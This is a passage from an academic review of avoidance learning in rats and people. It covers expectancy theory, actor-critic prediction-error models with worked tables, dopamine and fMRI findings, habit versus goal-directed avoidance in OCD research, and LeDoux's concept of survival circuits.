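Safety signals may also prevent fear from extinguishing. Suppose the warning leads a rat to expect a shock, and the signal produced by crossing leads it to expect none. When the rat crosses, the two expectations cancel out, and no shock comes. The safety signal already accounts for the missing shock, so the rat has no reason to learn that the warning has become harmless. Psychologists call this *protection from extinction*. This explanation of why fear might last is more exact than Solomon and Wynne's.

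Protection from extinction explains cases in which the warning remains frightening, but Kamin, Brimer and Black found that fear of the warning can decline while avoidance is still strong. A safety signal is also valuable only while the rat expects some chance of shock in the box, since otherwise the signal gives it no new information. Safety signals therefore explain what reinforces avoidance better than they explain why it persists when little fear remains.

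### Expectancy theory

Martin Seligman and James Johnston (1973) explained well-learned avoidance without fear relief. In their theory, the animal learns to expect no shock if it responds and shock if it does not, and it responds because of these expectations and its preference for no shock. Pavlovian fear also develops and may prompt responses early in training, but it can fade without weakening the response.

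The theory explains why Solomon's dogs kept jumping. A dog that jumps on every trial keeps confirming that jumping leads to no shock. It never finds out what would happen if it stayed, so it still expects staying to lead to a shock and has no reason to stop jumping. The same reasoning would apply to a person who always crosses the road to avoid a dog that has stopped biting people.

Moors would call this a goal-directed process, because the animal represents possible responses along with their outcomes. But an expectation does not produce movement by itself, and Seligman and Johnston say little about how it leads to a particular movement. Their theory must also explain the first successful response, which occurs before the animal can have learned that responding prevents shock. It can do so through fear, which elicits a range of responses.

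The glass barrier is a more direct test. A dog that cannot jump, and receives no shock, learns that its second expectation is wrong. It should then have much less reason to jump when the glass is removed, but most of Solomon's dogs jumped again. An expectancy theorist can reply that the dogs learned only that staying is safe when the glass is present. That is plausible, since the glass visibly changed the situation, but then blocking a response is not a reliable way to change the expectation.

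### How the actor-critic works

Moutoussis and colleagues (2008) and Maia (2010) approached the problem through *reinforcement learning*, the mathematical study of how an agent can learn from rewards and punishments. They used the *actor-critic*, an algorithm whose two parts Lloyd and Dayan (2016) describe in *Safety out of control*. The critic learns the value of each state, which is the total reward or punishment the agent can expect from then on. The actor stores how strongly the agent prefers each response in each state. Both learn from the same *prediction error*, the difference between how well things turn out and how well the critic predicted they would.

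If the agent moves from its current state to a next state, the prediction error is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the immediate reward or punishment and V is the critic's estimate of a state's value. The critic then changes its estimate for the current state by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate α:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The actor increases its preference for the response the agent has just made if the outcome is better than the critic predicted, and decreases it if the outcome is worse. The stronger the preference, the more likely the agent is to repeat the response.

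In a simple version of the shuttle box, a shock is worth −1, safety is worth 0, the warning's value starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The rat stays put and gets a shock on each of the first two trials, then crosses in time on every later trial.

| Trial | Response and outcome | Value of warning before | Prediction error | Value of warning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays, shock | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
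| 2 | Stays, shock | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | Crosses, safety | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.375 |
| 4 | Crosses, safety | −0.375 | +0.375 | −0.1875 |
| 5 | Crosses, safety | −0.1875 | +0.1875 | −0.09375 |

The first two trials correspond to Mowrer's first factor, since the warning comes to predict harm. On the third trial, the critic predicts −0.75, but the rat reaches safety, which has a value of 0. This outcome is 0.75 better than predicted, and the positive error strengthens crossing. The error corresponds to relief in Mowrer's second factor.

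The error also raises the value of the warning to −0.375, so the next crossing brings an error of +0.375. Each error is half the one before, so their total, 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.1875 + …, approaches 1.5. The learning rule gives the same result. The critic has to raise the warning's value by 0.75 in total, and each change is half the error, so the errors must add up to 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5.

The critic's predicted harm therefore fades towards 0, while the actor's preference for crossing keeps everything it has gained. If the actor's learning rate is also 0.5, that gain approaches 0.75. The two shocks have lowered the preference for staying by the same amount, so the difference between the two preferences approaches 1.5. Under a standard rule for turning preferences into choices, the rat would then cross on about 82% of trials. While the shock remains on, each trial on which the rat stays brings another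 shock, which makes staying less attractive and the next crossing a larger relief. The preference for crossing can therefore become much stronger with longer training.

The actor-critic explains how fear can fall while avoidance stays strong. In Mowrer's theory, nothing reinforces crossing once there is no fear left to reduce. In the actor-critic, a prediction error of zero leaves the preference for crossing unchanged. Only a negative error after crossing, or a positive error after some other response, would make the rat less inclined to cross. The model also explains how a response can improve after the shocks stop, because the first few crossings still turn out better than predicted.

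*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes an experiment in which rodents at first received shocks about ten seconds after a light and could not avoid them. The experimenters then made avoidance possible and switched the shock off at the same moment. Over the next 20 trials, the animals responded more and more quickly, although no response had ever prevented a shock. They kept avoiding for many trials, but by about 270 trials they often stayed past the time when the shock used to come.

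The simple example cannot produce this eventual decline, because nothing changes once its errors reach zero. The model in the same paper adds a small penalty for jumping. With a penalty of 0.05, the value of the warning settles at −0.05 after many jumps, since that is what the animal can expect if it jumps. If it then stays, it receives neither the penalty nor a shock, so the error is +0.05 and the preference for staying rises slightly. Because the animal still jumps almost every time, these errors are rare and the response fades slowly.

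The actor-critic model can also include safety signals. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* simulated rats that pressed a lever to avoid shock and received a signal during the safe interval between trials. In the original experiments, leaving out this signal sped up extinction in females but not in males. Changing two of the model's parameters reproduced this difference, and the results suggest that the signal can act as a positive or a negative reinforcer under different conditions. Two adjustable parameters make it easier to fit a known result, so a better test is the model's new prediction that the effect in females depends on how long the signal and the interval last and when the signal occurs.

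According to *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, actor-critic models combine elements of two-factor and expectancy theories, because they learn to choose responses that lead to better long-term results. But the actor does not store what those results are. Unlike the expectations that Seligman and Johnston described, its preference for crossing contains no record that crossing prevents shock.

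### What the model leaves unexplained

The glass barrier result is easier to explain with an actor-critic model than with expectancy theory. If the warning's value has already returned to nearly 0, the dog experiences almost no prediction error when it stays behind the glass and gets no shock. Its preference for jumping therefore persists, and it jumps when the glass is removed.

Punishment is a more serious problem for the actor-critic model. Suppose the warning's value has returned to 0 and the experimenter shocks the animal for crossing. The first two punished crossings produce errors of −1 and −0.5, which total −1.5 and cancel everything that successful crossing added to the preference. Yet most of Solomon's dogs continued to jump into shock. A larger stored preference could make the jumping last longer but would not explain why some dogs jumped more vigorously. Perhaps the new shocks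 increased fear, and fear made the dogs flee. In that case, an inborn reaction was helping to maintain a response that is wholly instrumental in the model.

Inborn reactions can also prevent avoidance. Lloyd and Dayan (2019), in *Pavlovian-instrumental interactions in active avoidance*, modelled a task in which rats had to approach some outcomes and avoid others. Instrumental learning alone could account for the rats that avoided well, but to account for those that avoided poorly, the model had to include Pavlovian responses that interfered with the correct action, much as freezing interferes with crossing a shuttle box. Combining Pavlovian responses with instrumental learning may also be necessary to explain the first successful response, because the actor can strengthen crossing only after the rat has crossed.

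The basic model is also slow to use new information. Lloyd and Dayan's 2016 review contrasts *model-free* learning, which stores values and preferences, with *model-based* learning, which stores what leads to what and can work out the consequences of a change. The actor-critic is model-free. If a safe compartment became dangerous while the rat was elsewhere, the actor would keep preferring to cross until crossing turned out badly. So stored preferences alone cannot explain the drop in crossing that Sears and colleagues found in moderately trained males.

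### Dopamine during the warning

Researchers can look for the prediction error in the brain by studying dopamine. When animals learn about rewards, brief bursts of activity in dopamine cells closely resemble the error in these models. An unexpected reward increases the cells' activity, and the increase gradually shifts from the reward to the earliest signal that predicts it.

Oleson, Gentry and colleagues (2012) measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens many times a second while rats avoided shock. A light came on for two seconds, and a lever appeared. If the rat pressed the lever in time, it received no shock, and a tone marked 20 seconds of safety. Otherwise, shocks began and continued until it pressed. When the recordings started, the rats were avoiding shock on about half the trials, so the experimenters could compare successful and failed trials that had the same warning.

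Dopamine rose during the safe period whether the rat had avoided the shock or escaped from it, which fits the idea that reaching safety produces a positive prediction error. During the warning, dopamine rose on trials when the rat went on to avoid the shock and fell on trials when it failed. In a separate test, a tone that had preceded inescapable shock also reduced dopamine. A critic would produce this fall if the warning had a negative value.

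The rise in dopamine during the warning is harder to explain with the worked example, because the warning's value there approaches 0 from below and never becomes positive. Such a warning should reduce dopamine less as training continues, but should not increase it. Lloyd and Dayan emphasise the difference between a state being better than expected and being good. If safety is good in itself, say worth +0.2, then the warning's value can rise above 0 as the rat learns that it leads to safety. Alternatively, the experimental box may be unpleasant between trials because shocks are frequent there, and the light may be an improvement because it comes with a lever and a chance of 20 safe seconds.

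Neither explanation fully accounts for the difference between trials. The light and lever were the same on every trial, so a critic that assigned them a single value would produce the same error each time. Dopamine also affects how vigorously an animal acts, and some of the rise may reflect the rat's preparation to press. The signal predicts avoidance, but the recordings alone cannot show how much of it reflects learning and how much reflects preparation.

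Experiments that change dopamine can test whether avoidance depends on it. Drugs that block dopamine receptors disrupt avoidance at doses that have little effect on escape, so the animals can still make the movement when the shock arrives. Darvas, Fadok and Palmiter (2011) restored dopamine to selected brain regions in mice that otherwise lacked it. The mice needed dopamine in both the amygdala and the whole striatum to learn avoidance, but only in the striatum to continue it. Learning and maintaining an avoidance response therefore have partly different requirements, as they do in the actor-critic. This does not show that the striatum stores preferences as the model proposes.

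### Is avoiding a loss rewarding for people?

Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, looked for a reward signal in people who had just avoided a loss. They scanned 16 participants with functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. On each trial, a participant chose between two abstract pictures. On reward trials, the better picture won a dollar 60% of the time and the worse one 30% of the time. On avoidance trials, the pictures had the same chances of preventing the loss of a dollar.

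Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that responds to many kinds of reward, increased both when participants won a dollar and when they avoided losing one. It decreased when they lost a dollar or missed a chance to win one. The blank screen they saw after avoiding a loss had therefore acquired some of the effect of a reward. Kim and colleagues relate this to *opponent process* theory, in which the end of an unpleasant state brings on a pleasant one.

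The response to good outcomes was no smaller in the second half of the experiment than in the first, so it does not look like a prediction error, which should shrink as people learn what to expect. If the brain treats safety as a reward in itself, safety can keep supporting avoidance after it stops being surprising. Safety would then also have the positive value that might explain why dopamine rises during the warning.

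Kim and colleagues found activity matching a reward prediction error in the ventral striatum on reward trials, but found none in any brain region on avoidance trials. This is evidence against a simple actor-critic account, but it is not strong. The group was small, and participants learned a less clear preference for the better picture on avoidance trials. Both would make an error signal harder to detect. Losing money may also affect the striatum differently than pain does.

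Unlike Solomon's dogs, the participants kept receiving reminders of what they were trying to avoid, because even the better picture led to a loss on 40% of avoidance trials. Kim and colleagues suggest that habit may also help to keep the response going when an animal avoids harm completely, and LeDoux has likewise added habit as a third factor to Mowrer's two.

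## Is the avoidance a habit or a goal-directed action?

After the shocks stop, a rat may keep crossing out of habit or because it still expects a shock if it stays. To find out which, the experimenter has to change something that should matter only to a rat that crosses because of the outcome it expects. *Outcome devaluation* changes how good or bad the outcome is, and *contingency degradation* changes whether the response affects the outcome.

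### The tests with food

Both tests come from experiments on hungry rats that press a lever for food. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) traces the devaluation procedure to Adams and Dickinson. A rat first learns to press for pellets. Then, away from the lever, it eats its fill of pellets, or the experimenter makes it sick after it eats them. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing produces nothing. If pellets still came, the rat could learn during the test that it no longer liked them, and even a habit would weaken. Without pellets, it can press less only by combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that it does not want them now. Moderately trained rats press less for the devalued food, but after extensive training they keep pressing.

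Experimenters degrade the contingency by giving the rat free food. Suppose pressing brings a pellet 20% of the time and not pressing never does. If free pellets then arrive 20% of the time when the rat is not pressing, pressing adds nothing. Food still follows each press as often as before, so a habit should persist, but a rat that presses to get more food should stop. Free food could also reduce pressing by filling the rat up. Experimenters can control for this by training two responses, each for a different food, and giving only one of the foods for free.

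### Why shock is harder

The outcome of successful avoidance is the absence of a shock, so there is no food pellet to devalue. The experimenter can make the shock less unpleasant, but that may also make the warning less frightening. If the rat then crosses less, it may be because the shock is less worth preventing or, as Mowrer's theory would predict, because the rat has less fear to escape.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using a single warning for two harms, such as a shock and a loud noise, and teaching the rat a different response to prevent each. Making the shock harmless might reduce the rat's fear of the warning, but that should weaken both responses. If only the response that prevents shock declined, the rat must have learned which response prevents which harm.

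Contingency degradation has a different problem. Shocks delivered whether or not the rat crosses punish crossing and may make the rat freeze, so even habitual crossing could weaken. Switching the shock off is closer to giving food regardless of what the rat does, because the rat is then safe whether or not it crosses. But a rat that always crosses never discovers that staying is safe too.

An experimenter can block the avoidance response so that the rat can learn that shock no longer follows the warning. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, male rats trained for 8 or 20 days avoided shock about equally well. They then heard the warning without shock while they had no way to avoid. When avoidance became possible again, 37% of the 8-day group persisted in avoiding, compared with 75% of the 20-day group.

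Lasting fear could explain much of this difference, even though it looks like a habit that grew with training. The 20-day rats had also been more anxious, and their fear had extinguished poorly while the response was unavailable. Longer extinction sessions prevented the harmful effects of the extra training. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* distinguishes habit from lasting fear more generally. When fear and avoidance both survive extinction, the animal may still consider the warning dangerous. Habit is a better explanation when the fear has gone and the avoidance remains.

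Sears and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by using a feedback tone, which gives the rat a real event to work for. They devalued the tone and also degraded the contingency between crossing and the tone. The results suggested that both females and males crossed partly to produce the tone, although the devaluation test had been informative only in males.

### A planner and a stored preference

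A small calculation shows why devaluation distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control. Suppose the effort of responding to a warning has a value of −0.1 and an unavoided shock has a value of −1.

| | Value of responding | Value of doing nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shock hurts | −0.1 | −1 | Respond |
| The shock is harmless | −0.1 | 0 | Do nothing |

Once a model-based planner learns that the shock is harmless, it compares the value of avoiding the shock (−0.1) with the value of doing nothing (0) and immediately stops avoiding it, even if it has never before done nothing and gone unharmed.

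A trained actor-critic, which is model-free, keeps responding. Its stored preference changes only through new prediction errors, and these now occur only when the agent happens to do nothing, as in the model with a small penalty for jumping. If its preference for responding exceeds its preference for doing nothing by 4, it does nothing on only about one trial in 56 under the standard choice rule, so the useless response can last a long time.

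LeDoux and Daw identify goal-directed actions with model-based control and habits with model-free control. The match is useful, but a model-based planner can also keep responding if it isn't sure that the shock has gone. In this example, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of shock is above 10%. An experimenter therefore needs to know how likely the subject thinks a shock is. A response that takes almost no effort makes a poor test, because even slight doubt would justify it.

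### Making shock less unpleasant for rats

In *Free-operant avoidance behavior by rats after reinforcer revaluation using opioid agonists*, Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014) used drugs to change the value of shock. Their rats learned to press a lever to avoid shocks that came without warning. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave the rats shocks they could not control. Some rats received these shocks under morphine or amphetamine, while others received the drug and the shocks at separate times. Later, all the rats had the lever again, with no drug and no shocks.

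Rats that had received shocks under either drug pressed less than those that had received the drug and the shocks separately. Both groups had experienced the drug and the shocks, so neither alone can explain the difference. Infusing an opioid drug directly into the periaqueductal grey or the shell of the nucleus accumbens had the same effect as morphine. The rats' avoidance therefore depended on how bad they now found the shock, which we would not expect if they were acting on a stored preference alone.

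The experiment used no warning tone whose meaning could change, but the box itself may have become less frightening. The results are therefore good evidence that avoidance can be sensitive to the value of shock, but weaker evidence that the rats were thinking ahead to what pressing would prevent. They also provide little evidence about how habits form, which would require comparing rats with different amounts of training.

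In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, the same group applied the method to a signal that followed each successful press. Rats that experienced this signal under morphine later pressed more to produce it when drug-free, but amphetamine had no such effect. Reduced fear of the box would not easily explain this increase. However, the rats could produce the signal during the test, so its higher value could have strengthened pressing directly, even in a model-free learner. Sears and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiment by omitting the feedback tone from the test.

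### Disconnecting the electrodes

People are easier to test, because an experimenter can remove a threat and tell them it is gone. Gillan and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, studied 25 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 25 without it. People with OCD often feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking, even when they know the acts are unnecessary. The participants learned to avoid shocks to either wrist by pressing the matching foot pedal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so only the warning for the other wrist still called for a response.

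After three training trials with each warning, both groups could hold back the unnecessary response. After about 30 more, the patients made it more often than the controls. The groups did not differ in their knowledge of the task, their expectation of shock or their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal. So greater fear or misunderstanding did not seem to explain the patients' extra responses, though those who pressed reported an urge to do so.

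*Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* repeated the comparison in a brain scanner with 37 patients and 33 controls, after 40 training trials per warning. The patients again made more unnecessary responses than the controls. The experimenters classed the 15 patients who made at least one as having formed a habit. This criterion is lenient, since a single press could be a lapse of attention. These 15 had more activity than the other patients in the caudate nucleus, a region that earlier work had linked to goal-directed control. The putamen, which researchers associate with habits, showed no such difference. The experimenters concluded that the patients may have had impaired planning rather than unusually strong habits.

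A devaluation test can't easily distinguish these possibilities. Suppose that the tendency to respond is

T = wG + (1 − w)H

where G is the planner's advantage for responding, H is the stored preference and w is the planner's share of control. The person responds if T is above 0. When the shock is harmless, G is −0.1. If H is 0.5 and w is 0.9, then T is −0.04 and the person stops. Raising H to 1.5 makes T +0.06, so a stronger habit produces the unnecessary response. But leaving H at 0.5 and lowering w to 0.7 makes T +0.08, so weaker planning produces it too.

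Some evidence favours weaker planning. Researchers can estimate the two kinds of control separately with a *two-step task*, in which a first choice usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another. If a reward follows a rare transition, a model-free learner tends to repeat its first choice, whereas a planner tends to switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the rewarding situation. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance* reports that people's success in a devaluation test correlates with their model-based, but not their model-free, learning on this task. It also reports more habitual learning about rewards in people with OCD, but no difference for losses. The losses were monetary and the task measures early learning, so this result does not directly contradict the shock experiments.

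The difference between patients and controls is not entirely reliable either. In another scanning experiment, 44 patients as a group did no worse than 46 controls after devaluation, although those who had been ill for longer did worse.

### Overtraining that did not produce habits

If practice builds avoidance habits, healthy people should also find it harder to stop avoiding after more training. De Wit and colleagues tried to show this in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, two of them on avoidance.

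| | Shock to a wrist | Unpleasant noise in one ear |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 74 | 72 |
| Training trials per warning | 2 or 33 | 4, 48 or 96 |
| Devaluation | Disconnecting one wrist's electrodes | Removing one earpiece |
| Fall in responding to the devalued warning | 74% | 79% |
| Change in responding to the other warning | 2% fall | 1% rise |

Participants in both experiments stopped most of the unnecessary responses, and longer training did not reliably make them worse at stopping. In the noise experiment, the effect of training was close to statistically significant (p = 0.062), but the pattern did not fit a growing habit, because people who had trained on two days were, if anything, better at stopping than those who had 48 trials on one day.

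The three experiments with rewards also failed to show that longer training produces habits. One compared pictures that people had seen 32 times with pictures they had seen 160 times. The other two tried to replicate the only published demonstration that overtraining produces habits in people, a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues with 31 participants. In one of these, the longer-trained group pressed an average of 11,407 times during training and the shorter-trained group 2,105 times, yet both groups pressed less for a snack they had just eaten their fill of.

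People may still form avoidance habits despite these failures. Even 96 trials may be too few, and de Wit and colleagues suggest that habits may show only when stress or a second task makes planning harder. Most of their tasks also offered a choice between two responses, and rats that have such a choice during training can remain goal-directed even after extensive practice. But the results make it risky to call a human response a habit just because the person has practised it.

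The leftover responses are also ambiguous. In the shock experiment, participants rated how sure they were that the devalued warning no longer meant shock, and the two groups averaged 86 and 83 out of 100. If these ratings are rough probabilities, participants saw a 14 to 17% chance of shock on average, which would be enough for the planner in the worked example to keep responding. Doubt is less likely to explain the difference that Gillan and colleagues found, because their patients and controls expected shock equally.

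*Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* gives a reason to still count persistence as habitual. Persisting takes effort, because the person has to keep an outdated rule in mind and make needless movements. Whether that effort is large enough to matter depends on the task.

*Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (Sallie, Casero and colleagues, 2025) reports a large online experiment in which people pressed keys to avoid hearing a scream or a scraping noise. The experimenters then devalued one sound by turning it down to 15% of its volume. Of the 443 people analysed, 237 never responded to the warning for the quieter sound and 206 responded at least once. Overall, people responded to this warning less than to the one for the loud sound, but more than to a cue that had always meant silence. The devaluation may have been too small to show whether the remaining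 responses were habitual.

But a quiet scream may still be worth avoiding. If, on a common scale, the unpleasantness of a loud scream is 1, that of a quiet one is 0.15, and the effort of responding is 0.1, a planner should keep responding. Unpleasantness need not fall in proportion to volume. However, people's ratings of the sounds did not predict how often they pressed, which is some evidence against this explanation. Sallie and colleagues did not test people early in training, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish habit formation from impaired goal-directed control.

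### Habit as a third factor

*The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* adds a third stage to Mowrer's two-factor theory. The rat learns to fear the tone, then learns to cross, and eventually crosses out of habit. LeDoux and Daw argue that this addition removes an old objection to instrumental accounts of avoidance. Mowrer's critics had assumed that an instrumental response must be goal-directed, so when animals kept avoiding after the shocks stopped, some critics inferred that the response was Pavlovian. But many of these animals had been trained extensively, so they may have been responding out of habit.

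The main evidence for a third stage is that overtrained avoidance can persist after damage to the amygdala. Rats need the lateral and basal nuclei to learn Sidman avoidance, but not to continue it after long training. Rabbits likewise need the amygdala to acquire avoidance but not to maintain it. A plateau in performance is not enough, because lesions still impaired shuttle-box crossing in rats that had reached one.

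LeDoux and Daw interpret this change using experiments on food. Rats with damage to the lateral and basal nuclei can still learn to press for food, but they do not press less when the food loses its value, even early in training. These nuclei therefore seem necessary for goal-directed pressing but not for habits. If the same is true of avoidance, an avoidance response that no longer needs them should be a habit.

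| Proposal | Evidence from avoidance | Evidence from food |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrained responses no longer need the lateral and basal amygdala | Lesions in rats and rabbits | Lesions in rats |
| These responses are habits | An inference from the lesions, with later support from devaluation in male rats | Devaluation tests |
| Habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum | Untested when LeDoux and Daw wrote | Lesion and inactivation experiments |
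| Learning a habit requires the central amygdala | Avoidance does not require it | Rats need it to acquire habits |

The inference from lesions to habit is weak, because an animal might come to store its expectation of shock outside the amygdala and still cross in order to prevent the shock. To test this, an experimenter would need to devalue the outcome in the same overtrained animals whose avoidance survived the damage.

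LeDoux and Daw also wrote in 2018 that devaluation evidence was not yet available for avoidance, but they overlooked the 2014 experiments on rats and people. Sears and colleagues have since filled another gap in the table by finding that goal-directed crossing depends on the dorsomedial striatum and habitual crossing on the dorsolateral striatum, as the food experiments had suggested.

Avoidance habits start differently from food habits. A pellet can reinforce lever pressing directly, so a rat can form a food habit without first pressing for a goal. In avoidance, the reinforcer is the absence of shock, which a rat has no reason to notice unless it has learned to expect shock. LeDoux and Daw suggest that this is why rats need the lateral and basal amygdala to learn avoidance but not to learn to press for food.

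### Avoiding harm by inference

LeDoux and Daw's deliberative actions depend on an outcome that the animal has inferred. An animal may know that one passage leads to a junction and that another leads from the junction to safety, without ever having taken the whole route. An animal that plans can combine these two facts and choose the route on its first attempt. In computing terms, it searches through several steps of a model, whereas a direct action–outcome association is a model with only one step.

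In experiments with food, rats with hippocampal damage still press a lever less when the food loses its value, but silencing the hippocampus impairs planning over several steps. These results suggest that the brain handles the two abilities differently. LeDoux and Daw expected the same division in avoidance, though nobody had tested it when they wrote.

An experiment by Augustson and Dougher, described by Krypotos and colleagues, comes close to showing deliberative avoidance in people. Participants learned to sort eight arbitrary stimuli into two groups of four. The experimenters then paired one stimulus from the first group with shock and presented one from the second without shock. Participants could prevent shocks by pressing a button, and they later pressed it more for other members of the first group, although none of these had been paired with shock. However, they had experienced what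 the button did, so they inferred the danger but not the outcome of their response. They may not even have reasoned about the danger, since learning to treat stimuli as equivalent could make fear spread among them automatically.

A stricter test would offer the person or animal a response they have never made, with a benefit they could work out only by combining separate facts. Only the first attempt is informative, because after that they have already experienced the outcome.

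Participants in the electrode experiments had never seen the warning pass harmlessly when they didn't respond, but they had heard that the wrist electrode was disconnected and could infer that no shock would follow. Fernando's rats had to feel the altered shock. People who stop pressing at once may therefore be deliberating, while a rat that passes its devaluation test may need only a simple association between pressing and shock.

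This kind of inference need not be conscious. People can prefer one stimulus to another because it is indirectly linked to a reward, yet be unable to report the link. Only people can give the reports used to distinguish explicit from implicit deliberation.

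## Which of these layers a survival circuit needs

A rat in the shuttle box may flinch, freeze, cross because it expects a shock, or cross out of habit. We can tell these responses apart and still not know which of them a mechanism must be able to produce to count as a survival circuit. LeDoux doesn't list the requirements. His definition mentions detecting a challenge and controlling responses that help meet it, but he then describes so many effects of activating the circuit that a reader could take almost any of them as essential.

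One way to compare the possible requirements is to imagine a mechanism that produces a single response and nothing else. Experiments on rats come close to four such cases:

- **Startle.** After amygdala damage, a rat still flinches at a loud noise.
- **Freezing.** Some rats freeze at the tone on trial after trial and do not learn to cross.
- **Early avoidance.** After damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a rat freezes much less but still learns to cross.
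- **Overtrained avoidance.** After long training, a rat keeps avoiding shock even without its lateral and basal amygdala.

Each of these animals still has other defences, so the question is about the mechanism behind the response, not the whole animal. A layer is *necessary* if every survival circuit has it, and *sufficient* if every mechanism that has it is a survival circuit.

### What the circuit contains and what it causes

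Some of what happens when a survival circuit becomes active happens outside the circuit. In the same way, a smoke alarm includes a detector and a siren, and the evacuation that follows is an effect of the alarm.

In LeDoux's account, survival circuits do not control learned actions. LeDoux (2014) uses "defensive survival circuit" for the circuit behind the responses that innate and learned threats elicit. He suggests a separate name, "defensive motivational circuits", for the circuits that control avoidance and other goal-directed actions. In *Feelings*, LeDoux (2015) makes the same distinction between survival circuits, which control innate reactions, and the circuits for goal-oriented actions.

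The body-wide state that follows activation is also an effect. In LeDoux's view, this state consists of the animal's reactions, its arousal and the feedback from its body, and it develops too slowly to cause freezing. Many researchers have held instead that a central state of fear makes an animal freeze. The body-wide state may still contribute to other responses as the encounter goes on. LeDoux leaves open whether the state as a whole does anything that its components do not do separately.

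Something outside a mechanism could still be necessary for that mechanism to count as a survival circuit. For example, a person must have a child to be a parent, although the child is not part of the parent. Similarly, someone could accept that learned action depends on other circuits but hold that a mechanism must influence learned action to be a survival circuit. We therefore cannot tell which layers a survival circuit needs from where LeDoux draws its boundary, and each possible requirement needs its own argument.

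### Is a reflex enough?

The argument that a reflex is enough has two premises:

1. A survival circuit is any mechanism that detects a challenge and controls a response that helps to meet it.
2. The startle pathway detects a sudden noise and stiffens the neck and back, which helps against an attack.

It follows that the startle pathway is a survival circuit. The ability of bacteria to withdraw from harm doesn't support this conclusion, even though LeDoux traces survival circuits back to it. LeDoux also writes that survival *functions* in single-celled organisms predate neurons and circuits, so a bacterium can perform a survival function without having a survival circuit.

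The first premise is weaker because it leaves out a mechanism that computes whether a stimulus is of the kind the circuit deals with, which LeDoux calls a key component. The startle pathway responds to any noise that is loud and sudden enough, whether it comes from a pouncing cat or a dropped tray. It also sets no priorities, since the flinch ends almost at once and does not commit the rat to dealing with a danger.

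A survival circuit's evaluation may be just as simple. A few chemicals in a cat's odour are enough to trigger one, and LeDoux includes very loud sounds among the innate threats for rodents. But the two mechanisms still differ in what they control and what they can learn. A defence circuit organises a whole pattern of behaviour and bodily changes, whereas the startle pathway produces only a flinch. The startle pathway also doesn't learn about threats on its own, since a learned threat strengthens the flinch only if the amygdala is intact.

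Loud sounds can also be innate threats, so one bang may set off both mechanisms. The rat flinches and may then freeze. The freezing is evidence of an active defence circuit, but the flinch still comes from the startle pathway.

A reflex is not enough for a survival circuit. If it were, all four mechanisms would count, because each responds to a noise or a warning in a way that tends to protect the rat, and "survival circuit" would mean little more than "defensive mechanism". A reflex is not necessary either, because the pathways for freezing do not run through the pathway for startle.

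### Threat evaluation with an inborn reaction

On the most direct reading of LeDoux, a survival circuit must evaluate threats and organise an inborn reaction to them. In the 2012 paper, LeDoux writes that the computation is meant to determine whether a trigger is present and, if so, to start suitable innate responses. The mechanism for freezing does both. The mechanism for startle doesn't qualify because it doesn't evaluate threats. Early avoidance depends on evaluating the tone, but it doesn't qualify either, because crossing is a learned response, which LeDoux assigns to the motivational circuits. Overtrained avoidance is excluded for the same reason.

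However, LeDoux does not expect an immediate reaction every time a survival circuit is activated. A threat usually elicits one, but a hungry animal cannot eat if there is no food nearby. LeDoux says the main effect then is to change processing throughout the brain in ways that help the animal reach food. In his diagram of the consequences of activation, he lists innate responses only as "potentially activated". A mouse already in its shelter may also detect a threat and stay where it is. The requirement must therefore be that the circuit can control an innate reaction when the situation calls for one.

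This version covers the case of the hungry animal, since eating is an innate response that its feeding circuit controls once food is within reach. It does not explain why the response has to be innate.

### Function and hard-wiring

LeDoux defined survival circuits by function, so that animals with very different movements could share them. Yet he repeatedly describes the responses as hard-wired, and in *Feelings* he calls the circuits themselves hard-wired.

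These two descriptions can conflict. An animal might recognise predators from birth but have to learn every defence by copying its parents. Its mechanism for detecting threats and controlling protective responses would be a survival circuit by function, even though none of those responses would be hard-wired.

One solution is to treat hard-wiring as a fact about the survival circuits we know. Biologists can define a heart as an organ that pumps blood and then discover that natural hearts consist of muscle, without adding muscle to the definition. Similarly, every known survival circuit might control some inborn responses without the definition requiring it.

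Another solution depends on what "function" means. A mechanism's function can be what it does now or what natural selection favoured it for doing. LeDoux refers to the "evolved function" of a circuit, which suggests the second meaning. If a mechanism has an evolved function, an animal must inherit at least part of it. That part could be the detector or its connections to arousal, so a circuit can have an evolved function without its responses being innate.

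LeDoux allows innate responses some flexibility, but this does not cover the imaginary animal, which has no inborn responses to adjust. His reasons for defining circuits by function are stronger than his reasons for requiring innate responses. If function defines the circuit, a survival circuit must control some protective response, but that response need not be inborn, even though inborn reactions are the most familiar kind.

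### Must the circuit drive learned action?

On a more demanding view, a survival circuit must also motivate and reinforce learned action. LeDoux's table of the roles of a stimulus gives this view some support. The tone that triggers a defence circuit can also be an *incentive*, which invigorates and guides learned action, and a *reinforcer*, which helps the animal learn something new. If the tone has all three roles because it activates one circuit, a mechanism that only produced reactions would perform only some of a survival circuit's functions.

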